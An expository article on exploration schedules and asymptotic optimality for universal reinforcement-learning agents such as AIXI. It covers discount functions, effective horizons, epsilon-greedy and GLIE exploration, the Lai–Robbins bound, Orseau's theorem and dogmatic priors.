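# Exploration schedules and asymptotic optimality for universal agents

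## Agents, environments and the meanings of asymptotic optimality

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its theory assumes an environment with a manageable number of states, which the agent can visit repeatedly. General reinforcement learning drops that assumption. What happens next may depend on the entire history, the agent may see only part of the environment, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent for this setting, with a single rule of behaviour meant to do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate.

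A universal agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to explore by taking actions with uncertain consequences, giving up the reward that familiar actions would have brought. An exploration schedule determines when the agent explores and for how long. The usual test of whether it has explored well is asymptotic optimality, which requires its behaviour to become, at late times, as good as the best possible behaviour in its actual environment. The agent must explore enough to avoid permanently missing something better, while still leaving itself time to use what it has found.

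The subject grew out of work on AIXI, a universal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal in one sense, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it stops exploring too soon. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) then distinguished strong from weak asymptotic optimality and asked whether any agent could achieve either. The answers depend on the definitions, especially on how the agent weighs the near future against the far future.

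### The interaction loop

At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. The history h_t is the sequence a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, …, a_{t−1}, e_{t−1} of all actions and percepts before step t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

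A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action a after every history h. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(e | h, a) to each percept e after every history h and action a. A policy or environment is deterministic if all its probabilities are 0 or 1. The probability of a finite history is the product, over all its steps, of the action's probability under π and the percept's probability under ν.

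The environment's response to an action may depend on the entire history of interaction. In the simplest special case, the multi-armed bandit, the reward depends only on the current action, as if the agent were choosing among slot machines with fixed odds. In other environments, an action that has never produced a reward may start producing one after a million steps. The model places the agent outside the environment, so that the two affect each other only through actions and percepts, an idealisation that matters for physical machines.

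The agent is expected to cope only with environments in some countable class M that contains the true one, μ. The usual choice is the class of all computable environments, those whose percept probabilities a program can calculate. This class is countable because programs are finite strings. Lattimore and Hutter defend this choice partly on philosophical grounds, arguing that no larger class is of much interest if the physical universe is computable, possibly with the help of random noise. Their theorems concern the deterministic environments in the class, while Leike's also cover the stochastic ones.

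### Prior, posterior and AIXI

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior w, which gives each environment ν in M a positive weight w(ν), the weights summing to 1. Averaging the environments by these weights produces the Bayesian mixture

ξ = Σ_ν w(ν) ν,

which predicts percepts as an environment does. After history h the weight of ν changes to its posterior

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. Suppose that M contains just two environments of equal prior weight, and that a certain action earns reward 1 with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and otherwise earns nothing. Three rewarded tries in a row have probability 0.512 in the first environment and 0.008 in the second, so the posterior weight of the first rises from 0.5 to about 0.985. If the environments are deterministic, a single wrong prediction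 sends a weight to zero, and the survivors keep their relative proportions.

The posterior changes only when environments assign different probabilities to the percepts that follow the agent's actions. If two environments differ only in what would follow an untried action, data from other actions cannot distinguish them, so a learning agent has to explore.

The Bayes-optimal agent for w is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward under ξ. AIXI is the case in which w(ν) is proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The thesis *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes this prior as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Ockham's preference for simple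 ones. The standard definition uses a somewhat larger class, which also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. A program can list every environment in this larger class, but no program can list exactly the computable ones. The definition also depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as a combination of universal induction, which uses a prior to make forecasts, and sequential decision theory, which chooses actions by maximising expected value. AIXI is optimal by construction, but only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using the universal prior, but AIXI may not earn the most in each one. An agent can therefore have a high average and still do badly forever in an environment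 with little weight. Asymptotic optimality rules this out because it requires success in every environment in the class.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An endless stream of rewards can have an infinite sum, so the theory weights them. A discount function assigns to the reward at step t a weight γ_t ≥ 0, with a finite total. Write Γ_t for the sum of the weights from step t onwards, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …, and assume that it never reaches zero, since otherwise nothing after some date would matter and there would be no long run to study. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h_t is

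V^π_ν(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_t],

with the expectation taken over the futures that π and ν produce from h_t. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every time, so that values at step 10 and step 10 million are comparable. Without that division every value would shrink towards zero as t grew, and all policies would look equally good in the end. The optimal value V*_ν(h_t) is the highest value that any policy attains from h_t. Under the assumptions made so far, every environment has a deterministic policy that attains it after every history.

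Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, adopted this form of value to avoid a fixed final date, which no longer makes sense late in an agent's life. A date that moves ahead of the agent can produce very poor policies. Discount weights avoid these problems because they are tied to specific time steps. The reward at step 500 has weight γ_500 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or step 499, so a plan that was best when the agent made it is still best when the agent carries it out.

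The effective horizon H_t(ε) measures how far ahead such an agent effectively looks. It is the smallest k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε. At most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next H_t(ε) steps, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, later events can change the value at time t by at most ε. Two policies that behave identically for the next H_t(ε) steps therefore have values within ε of each other in every environment.

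The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1. Then Γ_t = γ^t/(1−γ), the ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is γ^k, and the horizon is ln ε / ln γ rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives 4.605/0.01005 ≈ 458.2, so the horizon is 459 steps. It does not depend on t, so it stays the same throughout the agent's lifetime.

Under the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), which Lattimore and Hutter use in one of their impossibility proofs, the horizon grows linearly with the agent's age. Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum from t onwards telescopes to Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is then t/(t+k), which falls to ε when k reaches t(1/ε − 1). For ε = 0.01 the horizon is 99t, so an agent that has lived for 1,000 steps looks 99,000 steps ahead. Half of the remaining weight lies beyond the next t steps, a period as long as the agent's life so far. Hutter (2006), in *General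 Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes the same linear growth for all power discounts γ_k = k^−α with α > 1.

There are cases in between. Leike uses weights e^(−√k)/√k, for which Γ_t is about 2e^(−√t). Solving for the horizon gives about 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))², which grows without bound but takes up an ever smaller fraction of the time elapsed. (Leike's table omits the factor 2, which makes no difference to the rate of growth.)

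| Weights γ_k | Γ_t | H_t(0.01) at t = 100 | at t = 10,000 | at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k | 100 · 0.99^t | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 2e^(−√t) | about 110 | about 940 | about 9,200 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/t | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

Lattimore and Hutter saw no reason to forbid such variety in an artificial agent, since humans generally become less short-sighted with age. They also had a mathematical reason for allowing it: whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists depends on how the horizon grows.

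The 2011 paper defines H_t(p) differently, as the smallest h for which the steps from t to t+h inclusive carry more than a fraction p of the remaining weight. Its p is the share already covered, while ε here is the share still outstanding, so the H_t(1/4) in its proofs corresponds to H_t(3/4) here. The two values also differ by one step, because the steps from t to t+h contain h+1 rewards. For γ = 0.99, the older definition gives 28 and the present one 29. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the present convention but with "less than ε" in place of "at most ε", which matters only when the ratio equals ε.

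### Three ways of becoming optimal

Let a policy π act in the true environment μ. At each time t compare the best achievable value with the value of carrying on with π:

gap_t = V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t).

The gap lies between 0 and 1. It is random because h_t depends on chance events in the environment and on any randomness in the policy. Random sequences can approach zero in several inequivalent ways, and each gives a notion of optimality.

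A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, gap_t goes to zero. It is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap E[gap_t] goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the running average (gap_1 + … + gap_t)/t goes to zero. In each case, the same policy must satisfy the condition for every μ in the class. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak notions for deterministic environments, and Leike and colleagues use the version in mean.

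Convergence in mean is equivalent here to convergence in probability, which requires that for every ε > 0 the probability of a gap larger than ε goes to zero. Convergence in mean implies convergence in probability because, by Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most E[gap_t]/ε. The converse holds because no gap exceeds 1, so E[gap_t] is at most ε plus the probability of a gap larger than ε. Leike and colleagues compare asymptotic optimality in mean to "probably approximately correct" guarantees, under which a learner is nearly right with high probability after a stated number of steps. Asymptotic optimality in mean gives the same guarantee without stating the number, and Leike and colleagues think that rates of convergence are likely to be impossible for classes this large.

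Strong optimality implies the other two. If a sequence goes to zero, so does its running average, and if a sequence bounded by 1 goes to zero with probability 1, its expectation does too. Neither of the weaker notions implies the strong one, and neither implies the other.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition looks more arbitrary than the strong one. It is meant to let an agent make serious errors forever, as long as they fill a vanishing fraction of its life. They believe that an agent cannot learn the true environment otherwise. *A Model-Free Universal AI* later relaxes the strong definition in a different way. It proves that a new agent, AIQI, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that the agent's value eventually stays within a fixed tolerance ε of the optimal value.

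All these definitions measure the gap along the history that the agent itself has produced. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly describes strong optimality as convergence "on policy". At time t, the definitions compare two ways of continuing from the agent's current situation and ignore what a better agent would have achieved in the first t steps. An agent that has entered a trap, where every action is equally bad, therefore has a gap of zero and counts as optimal.

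Under an older, more demanding notion, a policy is self-optimising if the gap goes to zero along every infinite history, including histories that the policy would never produce. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a class admits any self-optimising policy, then AIXI is self-optimising in that class too. But Lattimore and Hutter point out that the exploring agent they construct cannot be self-optimising even on average, because it has to choose its own actions. If someone else chose all the actions in a history, and those actions were uninformative, the evidence the agent needs may never appear. An agent judged by its own history has control over the data it learns from, and a good exploration schedule uses that control.

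### Errors at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

A small example from Leike's thesis shows that the notions differ. A bandit has two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and rewards are discounted geometrically. The agent pulls the worse arm at time steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) and the better arm at all other steps. By step 2^20 = 1,048,576, it has made 21 errors.

The optimal value is always 1. When the agent makes an error, it loses a reward that carries a share γ_t/Γ_t = 1 − γ of the remaining weight, so the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the gap is at least 0.01 whether the error occurs at step 4 or step 1,048,576. The gap keeps returning to at least this level, so it does not go to zero. Since nothing in the example is random, the expected gap equals the actual gap, and the policy is not asymptotically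 optimal in mean either.

The average gap still goes to zero, as weak optimality requires, because each doubling of the time adds only one error. An error at time s also lowers the value j steps earlier by (1−γ)γ^j, and these amounts sum to less than 1 over all earlier steps. The gaps over the first 1,048,576 steps therefore sum to no more than about 21, and their average is about 0.00002. Lattimore and Hutter mention a stricter variant of weak optimality that would allow fewer serious errors in n steps than any fixed multiple of log n. This agent would fail it, since the number of its errors grows in proportion to log n.

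Whether the agent meets the strong criterion depends on the discount function. If the agent and the bandit stay the same but the discount function is γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), an error at time t loses only a share γ_t/Γ_t = 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. The later errors at 2t, 4t and so on add less again, so the whole gap stays below 4/(3t) and goes to zero. The same behaviour therefore meets the strong criterion in this one bandit. Isolated errors barely reduce a far-sighted agent's value in the long run, but errors that last for a whole effective horizon use up most of the remaining weight under any discount function.

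### How often a random event recurs

An agent can choose its exploration times at random instead of fixing them in advance. At each step t, it explores with probability p_t, independently of its choices at other steps, and p_t falls over time. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1 if the p_t sum to infinity, and only finitely often with probability 1 if the sum is finite.

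The sum of the p_t is the expected number of events that occur, so if it is finite, the probability that infinitely many occur is zero. This argument does not need independence. If the sum is infinite, then by independence the probability that no event occurs from time T to time N is the product of the factors 1 − p_t, which is at most exp(−(p_T + … + p_N)). This bound goes to zero as N grows, so with probability 1 another event occurs after every time T.

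The boundary between exploring forever and eventually stopping lies close to p_t = 1/t. At this rate, the expected number of exploration events is about 14 in the first million steps and grows without limit, like the logarithm of time. The agent therefore never stops exploring, but the fraction of steps at which it begins to explore approaches zero. With p_t = 1/t², the expected total over all time is about 1.64, so the agent eventually stops exploring.

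The lemmas also give the missing example, a policy that is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. The environment is again the two-armed bandit with geometric discounting. At each time 2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the agent pulls the worse arm with probability 1/n, then keeps pulling the same arm until time 2^(n+1). From time 2^n onwards, the chance of a wrong pull at any given step is at most 1/n, so the expected gap is also at most 1/n and goes to zero. But the fractions 1/n sum to infinity and the draws are independent, so with probability 1 the agent spends infinitely many of these stretches on the worse arm. Each stretch is as long as all the time before it, and the gap is close to 1 for most of a bad stretch, so by the end of one the running average of the gap has risen back to about one half.

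## Decreasing exploration in bandits and finite-state problems

The multi-armed bandit with fixed reward distributions is the simplest problem in which a decreasing exploration schedule works. By the law of large numbers, an agent that tries every arm infinitely often learns each arm's mean reward. If the fraction of trials it spends exploring also goes to zero, its average reward approaches the mean reward of the best arm.

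*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) describes an early rule of this kind, which Robbins had proposed for two arms. The agent fixes two increasingly sparse sequences of times in advance, for instance the perfect squares and the numbers just after them (2, 5, 10, 17, ...). It pulls the first arm at the times in one sequence and the second arm at the times in the other. At every other step, it pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. With these sequences, the agent makes about 1,000 forced trials of each arm in a million steps. Whether that is too many or too few depends on the arms' unknown mean rewards.

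### The ε-greedy rule

At step t, the ε-greedy rule explores with probability ε_t by picking an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. The usual measure of performance is regret, the undiscounted expected reward lost up to a given time compared with the best policy. If Δ_j is the difference between the best mean reward and that of arm j, the regret after n steps is the sum, over the inferior arms, of Δ_j times the expected number of pulls of arm j.

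With a constant ε the regret grows in proportion to time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, let the rate fall as

ε_t = min(1, cK/(d²t)),

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant that the user chooses, and d is a lower bound, known beforehand, on every inferior arm's Δ_j. They proved that for large enough c the probability of pulling a given inferior arm at step t is at most c/(d²t) plus terms that vanish faster than 1/t. Summed over n steps, this allows each inferior arm about (c/d²) ln n pulls, so the regret grows only logarithmically.

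The leading term c/(d²t) is the probability ε_t/K that the random draw lands on the inferior arm. The agent can also pull that arm because its average looks best, but then the average of either that arm or the best arm must be wrong by at least Δ_j/2. By step t the expected number of random trials of each arm is of order (c/d²) ln t. Bernstein's inequality shows that an arm rarely receives fewer than half of its expected trials, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that an average over that many trials is rarely so far off. Both failure probabilities fall like powers of t, and a larger c makes them fall faster. (Auer and colleagues suggest c > 5. One line of their proof loses a factor of 1/2. With the factor restored, c > 5 still suffices for d up to about 0.7, and c > 10 suffices for every d.)

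### An example with two arms

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.2 on average compared with the better arm. Random exploration picks the worse arm half the time, so each exploratory step loses 0.1 on average. Over a million steps, the schedules compare as follows.

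| ε_t | Expected exploratory steps | Expected loss from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | about 15,000 | about 1,500 |
| min(1, 100/t) | about 1,021 | about 102 |
| 1/t² | about 1.6 | about 0.2 |

The third schedule is Auer and colleagues' formula with K = 2, d = 0.2 and c = 2. It explores on each of the first 100 steps and about 921 times after that. This c is too small for their theorem, but in this bandit the averages are still accurate enough that, on a rough normal approximation, mistaken greedy choices add less than 1 to the loss.

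The last schedule loses the least reward to exploration but can still do worst overall. The agent explores at step 1, and with probability about one half it never explores again, since the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… equals 1/2. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, its first pull is of the worse arm and yields a reward of 1. If an untried arm is given an average of 0, the worse arm's average then stays above the better arm's until the agent explores again. So with probability at least 0.1 the agent pulls the worse arm a million times and loses 200,000. Its expected loss is at least 20,000, twice the loss from exploration under the constant rate. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) bounds the regret of greedy rules from above and below, using an approximation to the probability that the agent gets stuck on a worse arm in this way.

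### The Lai–Robbins bound

No rule that does well on every bandit can explore much less than logarithmically. Lai and Robbins considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n, whatever the means of the arms. The condition excludes rules such as "always pull the first arm", which has no regret when the first arm happens to be the best. They proved that any rule satisfying it must, in the long run, pull each inferior arm j at least about

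(ln n)/D_j

times in n steps. Here D_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of arm j and the best arm, which measures how much evidence one pull of arm j gives, on average, that it is not as good as the best.

The proof compares the bandit with a second one that differs only in arm j, which is now slightly better than all the others. In the second bandit, a good rule must pull arm j almost all the time, so the probability that it pulls arm j only about ln n times is at most of order n^(a−1), for any a > 0. Only rewards from arm j distinguish the two bandits, and after m pulls of arm j the data are typically about e^(m·D_j) times as likely under the original bandit as under the second. If m is below (1 − δ)(ln n)/D_j, for some small δ > 0, this factor is less than n^(1−δ). The probability of so few pulls in the original bandit is therefore at most about n^(a−δ),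 which goes to zero when a < δ.

In the two-armed example, D is 0.2 · ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081, so the bound is about 12.3 ln n pulls of the worse arm. Over a million steps, that is about 170 pulls and a loss of 34, though the bound is exact only in the limit. With the schedule min(1, 100/t), the agent pulls the worse arm about 510 times, three times as often.

A schedule of 10/t would give each arm only about 5 ln n random trials, well short of 12.3 ln n. Raising the constant helps in this bandit but fails in another whose arms are closer together, so the formula needs d. In simulations of 100,000 steps on seven bandits, Auer and colleagues found that a well-tuned schedule almost always performed best, but no single c worked reasonably well on all seven. When they set the constant too low, regret grew linearly.

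An exploration rate that falls more slowly than 1/t removes the need to know d but raises the minimum regret. By counting exploratory steps, *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) shows that regret over T steps is at least of order log T when the rate is proportional to 1/t, and at least of order T^α when it is proportional to 1/t^(1−α).

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than logarithmic regret. In a bandit, an exploration rate of a/t is enough for any a > 0. The rates sum to infinity, so the agent tries every arm infinitely often, and the greedy arm is eventually always the best one. The probability of exploring also goes to zero, and so does the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal even though it never stops making errors. The earlier agent that erred at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so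 on was not strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting because it was certain to err at those steps. An error that occurs with probability ε_t lowers the value in proportion to ε_t.

### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

In a finite-state Markov decision process, the agent observes which of finitely many states it is in, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. The greedy action in s is the one with the highest estimate.

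Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a learning policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if it meets two conditions:

1. It takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, with probability 1, it takes only greedy actions.

The algorithm SARSA(0), combined with a GLIE policy, provably learns the optimal Q-values and converges to an optimal policy in its behaviour. SARSA(0) moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and rewards of finite variance.

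The second condition matters because SARSA(0) estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploration. Singh and colleagues give a three-state problem in which one route passes through a state where a random action can lead to a poor return. That route is better for an agent that never explores, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9, but worse for one that explores half the time, with a value of 58.6 against 58.8. The condition is still standard. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) cites it as a requirement for methods of this type to reach the unrestricted optimum, but keeps ε fixed in its own method and aims for the best policy that explores at that rate.

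An ε-greedy policy is GLIE if it explores in state s with probability c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to s so far and 0 < c < 1. Counting visits separately for each state lets the agent complete long exploratory paths. For example, suppose an agent in a row of rooms can step forward or go back to the first room. Going back gives a small reward, and only the last room gives a large one, so the agent's greedy action is always to go back until it has seen the last room.

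If the exploration rate at time t is 1/t, the agent takes exploratory steps forward at both t and t + 1 with probability at most 1/(4t(t+1)). These probabilities sum to 1/4 over all t, so the agent has at most a one in four chance of ever seeing the third room. If the rate is instead c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has entered room s, a room entered only twice still has a rate of c/2, however much time has passed. The rates c/n in the first room sum to infinity, so the agent enters the second room infinitely often. The same argument then applies to the third room and every room after it.

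But the wait can be very long, because until the agent finds the last room, visits to each room grow only as the logarithm of visits to the previous room. With c = 0.9, a million visits to the first room lead to six or seven visits to the second and about one to the third.

### How fast agents learn under these schedules

Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) in the update with the highest estimate in s′. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, bound how fast its estimates converge when the agent mixes nearly greedy actions with random ones at a constant rate ε. Their bound contains the factor (ε/|A|)^r, where |A| is the number of actions and r is roughly the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra step in r makes the guaranteed rate of learning 20 times slower. A larger ε speeds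 up learning but leaves a permanent error, of order ε at most, in the agent's own behaviour.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for ordinary Q-learning in discounted problems with no fixed end. They define regret as the sum of the gaps between the optimal value and the agent's value, rescaled as in the definition of weak asymptotic optimality. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average gap goes to zero. With an exploration rate that falls slightly more slowly than n^(−0.1), they bound the regret after N steps by roughly N^(9/10). At that rate, the agent still explores about a quarter of the time after a million steps. The bound on the average gap falls like N^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many steps.

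Singh, Chandak and colleagues compare this with the N^(2/3) rate for ε-greedy exploration in bandits, and leave open whether Q-learning can match it. Both analyses use a smoothed version of the greedy choice. Nanda and Chen leave the exact ε-greedy rule to future work.

### Why the proof needs recurring states

The proof that c/n(s) is GLIE uses a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma that allows each choice to depend on earlier ones. At the i-th visit to a state, the agent takes any given action with probability at least c/(mi), where m is the number of actions. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent takes every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often.

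Because there are finitely many states, the agent must visit at least one infinitely often. Singh and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other. If the agent visited only some states infinitely often, an action in one of them would have a positive chance of leading to a state outside that group. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it would enter the outside state infinitely often, which is a contradiction. Every count n(s) therefore grows without limit, and every exploration rate c/n(s) goes to zero.

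Without recurrence, even the estimates can fail to converge. Nanda and Chen show this in processes with only one action per state, so exploration has no effect. If the process eventually leaves some state for good, Q-learning stops updating its estimate there, and a bad enough initial estimate stays wrong forever.

In general reinforcement learning, no history occurs twice, because each is longer than the one before. If the agent treated histories as states, every count would equal 1 and the exploration rate c/n would never fall. A rate that depends only on elapsed time does fall, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring at rate 1/t can miss behaviour that an environment shows only once every 2^t steps.

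## Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring too soon

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no exploration schedule. It explores exactly when it believes the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. This is not enough for even weak asymptotic optimality. Orseau showed this in refuting Hutter's conjecture about AIXI, and the result applies to every Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments, whatever its prior.

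A two-armed bandit shows the difficulty. The familiar arm always pays 1/2. The other arm either always pays 1, to which the agent assigns probability p, or always pays 0. One pull would show which. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, a pull that pays 0 lowers the agent's value by 0.005, while a pull that pays 1 raises it by 0.5, because the agent then keeps pulling the better arm. Trying the unfamiliar arm is therefore worthwhile only if 0.5p exceeds 0.005(1 − p), that is, if p is above 1/101, or about 0.0099.

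If p is 0.005, the agent never tries the arm, and pulling the familiar arm never changes p. If the untried arm actually pays 1, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value stays at 1/2 forever. A prior with a larger p would solve the problem in this bandit, but no prior solves it across all computable environments.

### What the agent does learn

The agent never rules out the true environment μ. If μ is deterministic, μ(h_t) is 1 and ξ(h_t) is at most 1, so the posterior weight w(μ) · μ(h_t)/ξ(h_t) never falls below the prior weight w(μ).

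In a stochastic environment, unlucky percepts can lower the posterior weight of the true environment μ, but with probability 1 it does not go to zero. This weight is the prior weight w(μ) divided by the ratio ξ(h_t)/μ(h_t). The ratio is nonnegative, and its expected next value under μ is never higher than its present value, so it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The ratio starts at 1, so by a standard inequality the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. A true environment with prior weight 0.001 therefore has at least a 99% chance of keeping a weight above 0.00001 forever.

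The weight of μ need not approach 1, because other environments may agree with μ about everything that follows the agent's own actions. The agent's predictions about those actions do become accurate. The mixture ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the two sets of predictions merge: as the history grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any future event goes to zero with probability 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, two values cannot differ by more than that largest difference. Leike concludes that for every policy π,

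V^π_ξ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 with probability 1,

on the histories that π itself produces in μ. Hutter had earlier proved a version in which the difference goes to zero in mean.

This result, on-policy convergence, applies only when the agent predicts the value of the policy that generates the history. In the bandit, the agent correctly predicts a value of 1/2 for the familiar arm. But it expects only 0.005 from always pulling the other arm, and never collects the evidence that would correct this estimate.

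### Orseau's theorem

Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal over a class that contains all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof starts from an environment μ with a home state and a corridor. In the home state, action β gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent there, while action α leads into the corridor. Every action in the corridor gives a reward of 0 until the agent returns to the home state.

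If the agent enters the corridor at time t, the corridor lasts for the effective horizon H_t(1/t), so at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining weight lies beyond it. For γ = 0.99, an agent that enters at step 1,000 goes without reward for 688 steps. Entering is therefore worth at most 0.001, compared with 1/2 for staying at home forever.

Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent enters the corridor infinitely often. The true value of its policy on these occasions is at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence the value the agent expects must also go to zero along these times. But μ is deterministic, so its posterior weight is always at least its prior weight w(μ). Staying at home earns 1/2 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so the agent expects at least w(μ)/2 from its best policy. This bound is positive and does not depend on t, so the expected value cannot go to zero. The agent therefore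 enters the corridor only finitely often.

For example, if w(μ) is 0.001, the agent stays at home once t exceeds 4,000 and it can predict its own value to within 0.00025. The corridor has to be so long because the proof requires the value of entering to fall below w(μ)/2, however small w(μ) is.

Staying at home is the best policy in μ, so the agent has not failed yet. Let t_0 be a time after its last visit to the corridor, and let μ′ be an environment that matches μ until t_0. After that, β still gives a reward of 1/2, but α gives a reward of 1 at every step. A program for μ′ needs only the number t_0 in addition to a program for μ, so μ′ is computable too. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule has the same history in both environments and keeps choosing β. From t_0 onwards it receives 1/2 per step when it could receive 1, and this constant gap of 1/2 rules out strong optimality, weak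 optimality and optimality in mean.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent never rules out μ′, but it comes to consider μ′ too unlikely to be worth checking. In some environments, α begins to give reward at some step k. Each time the agent tries α and gets no reward, it eliminates those in which the reward should already have appeared. Because the prior weights have a finite sum, the total weight of those that remain goes to zero as the failed attempts accumulate. But the agent still gives up nearly all the reward in its effective horizon with each new attempt.

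Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount function, so lack of exploration is not the only obstacle to strong optimality. They also constructed an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments under geometric discounting, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent is not even weakly optimal in that setting.

### The dogmatic prior

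Under Orseau's theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent may still explore a great deal before it stops, but with an unfortunate prior it may not explore at all. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy π, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected value stays above a small ε. They call this prior "dogmatic" because the agent sticks to an arbitrary policy to avoid a "hell" in which every reward is 0.

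The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ. An additional environment ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever from the agent's first deviation. The dogmatic mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The prior still gives every environment in the class a positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from π earns nothing if ν is true and has a value of at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so whenever that value is above ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

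With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it expects a value of at most 0.0099 from deviating. In a bandit with one arm that gives a reward of 0.1 and another that gives 1, such a prior can keep AIXI on the worse arm forever. Leike also considers a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic agent's average reward is 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random.

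An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes this last trap. It learns to predict when π will guess wrongly and earn nothing, and at those steps it loses nothing by trying another guess. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the later rewards that π will bring, so it keeps following π.

The dogmatic prior can leave ordinary environments with a fair share of their original weight. In the version in Leike's thesis, every environment keeps at least a fraction ε of that weight. For ε = 0.01, programs written in the original language need only seven extra bits to run in a language that yields the dogmatic prior.

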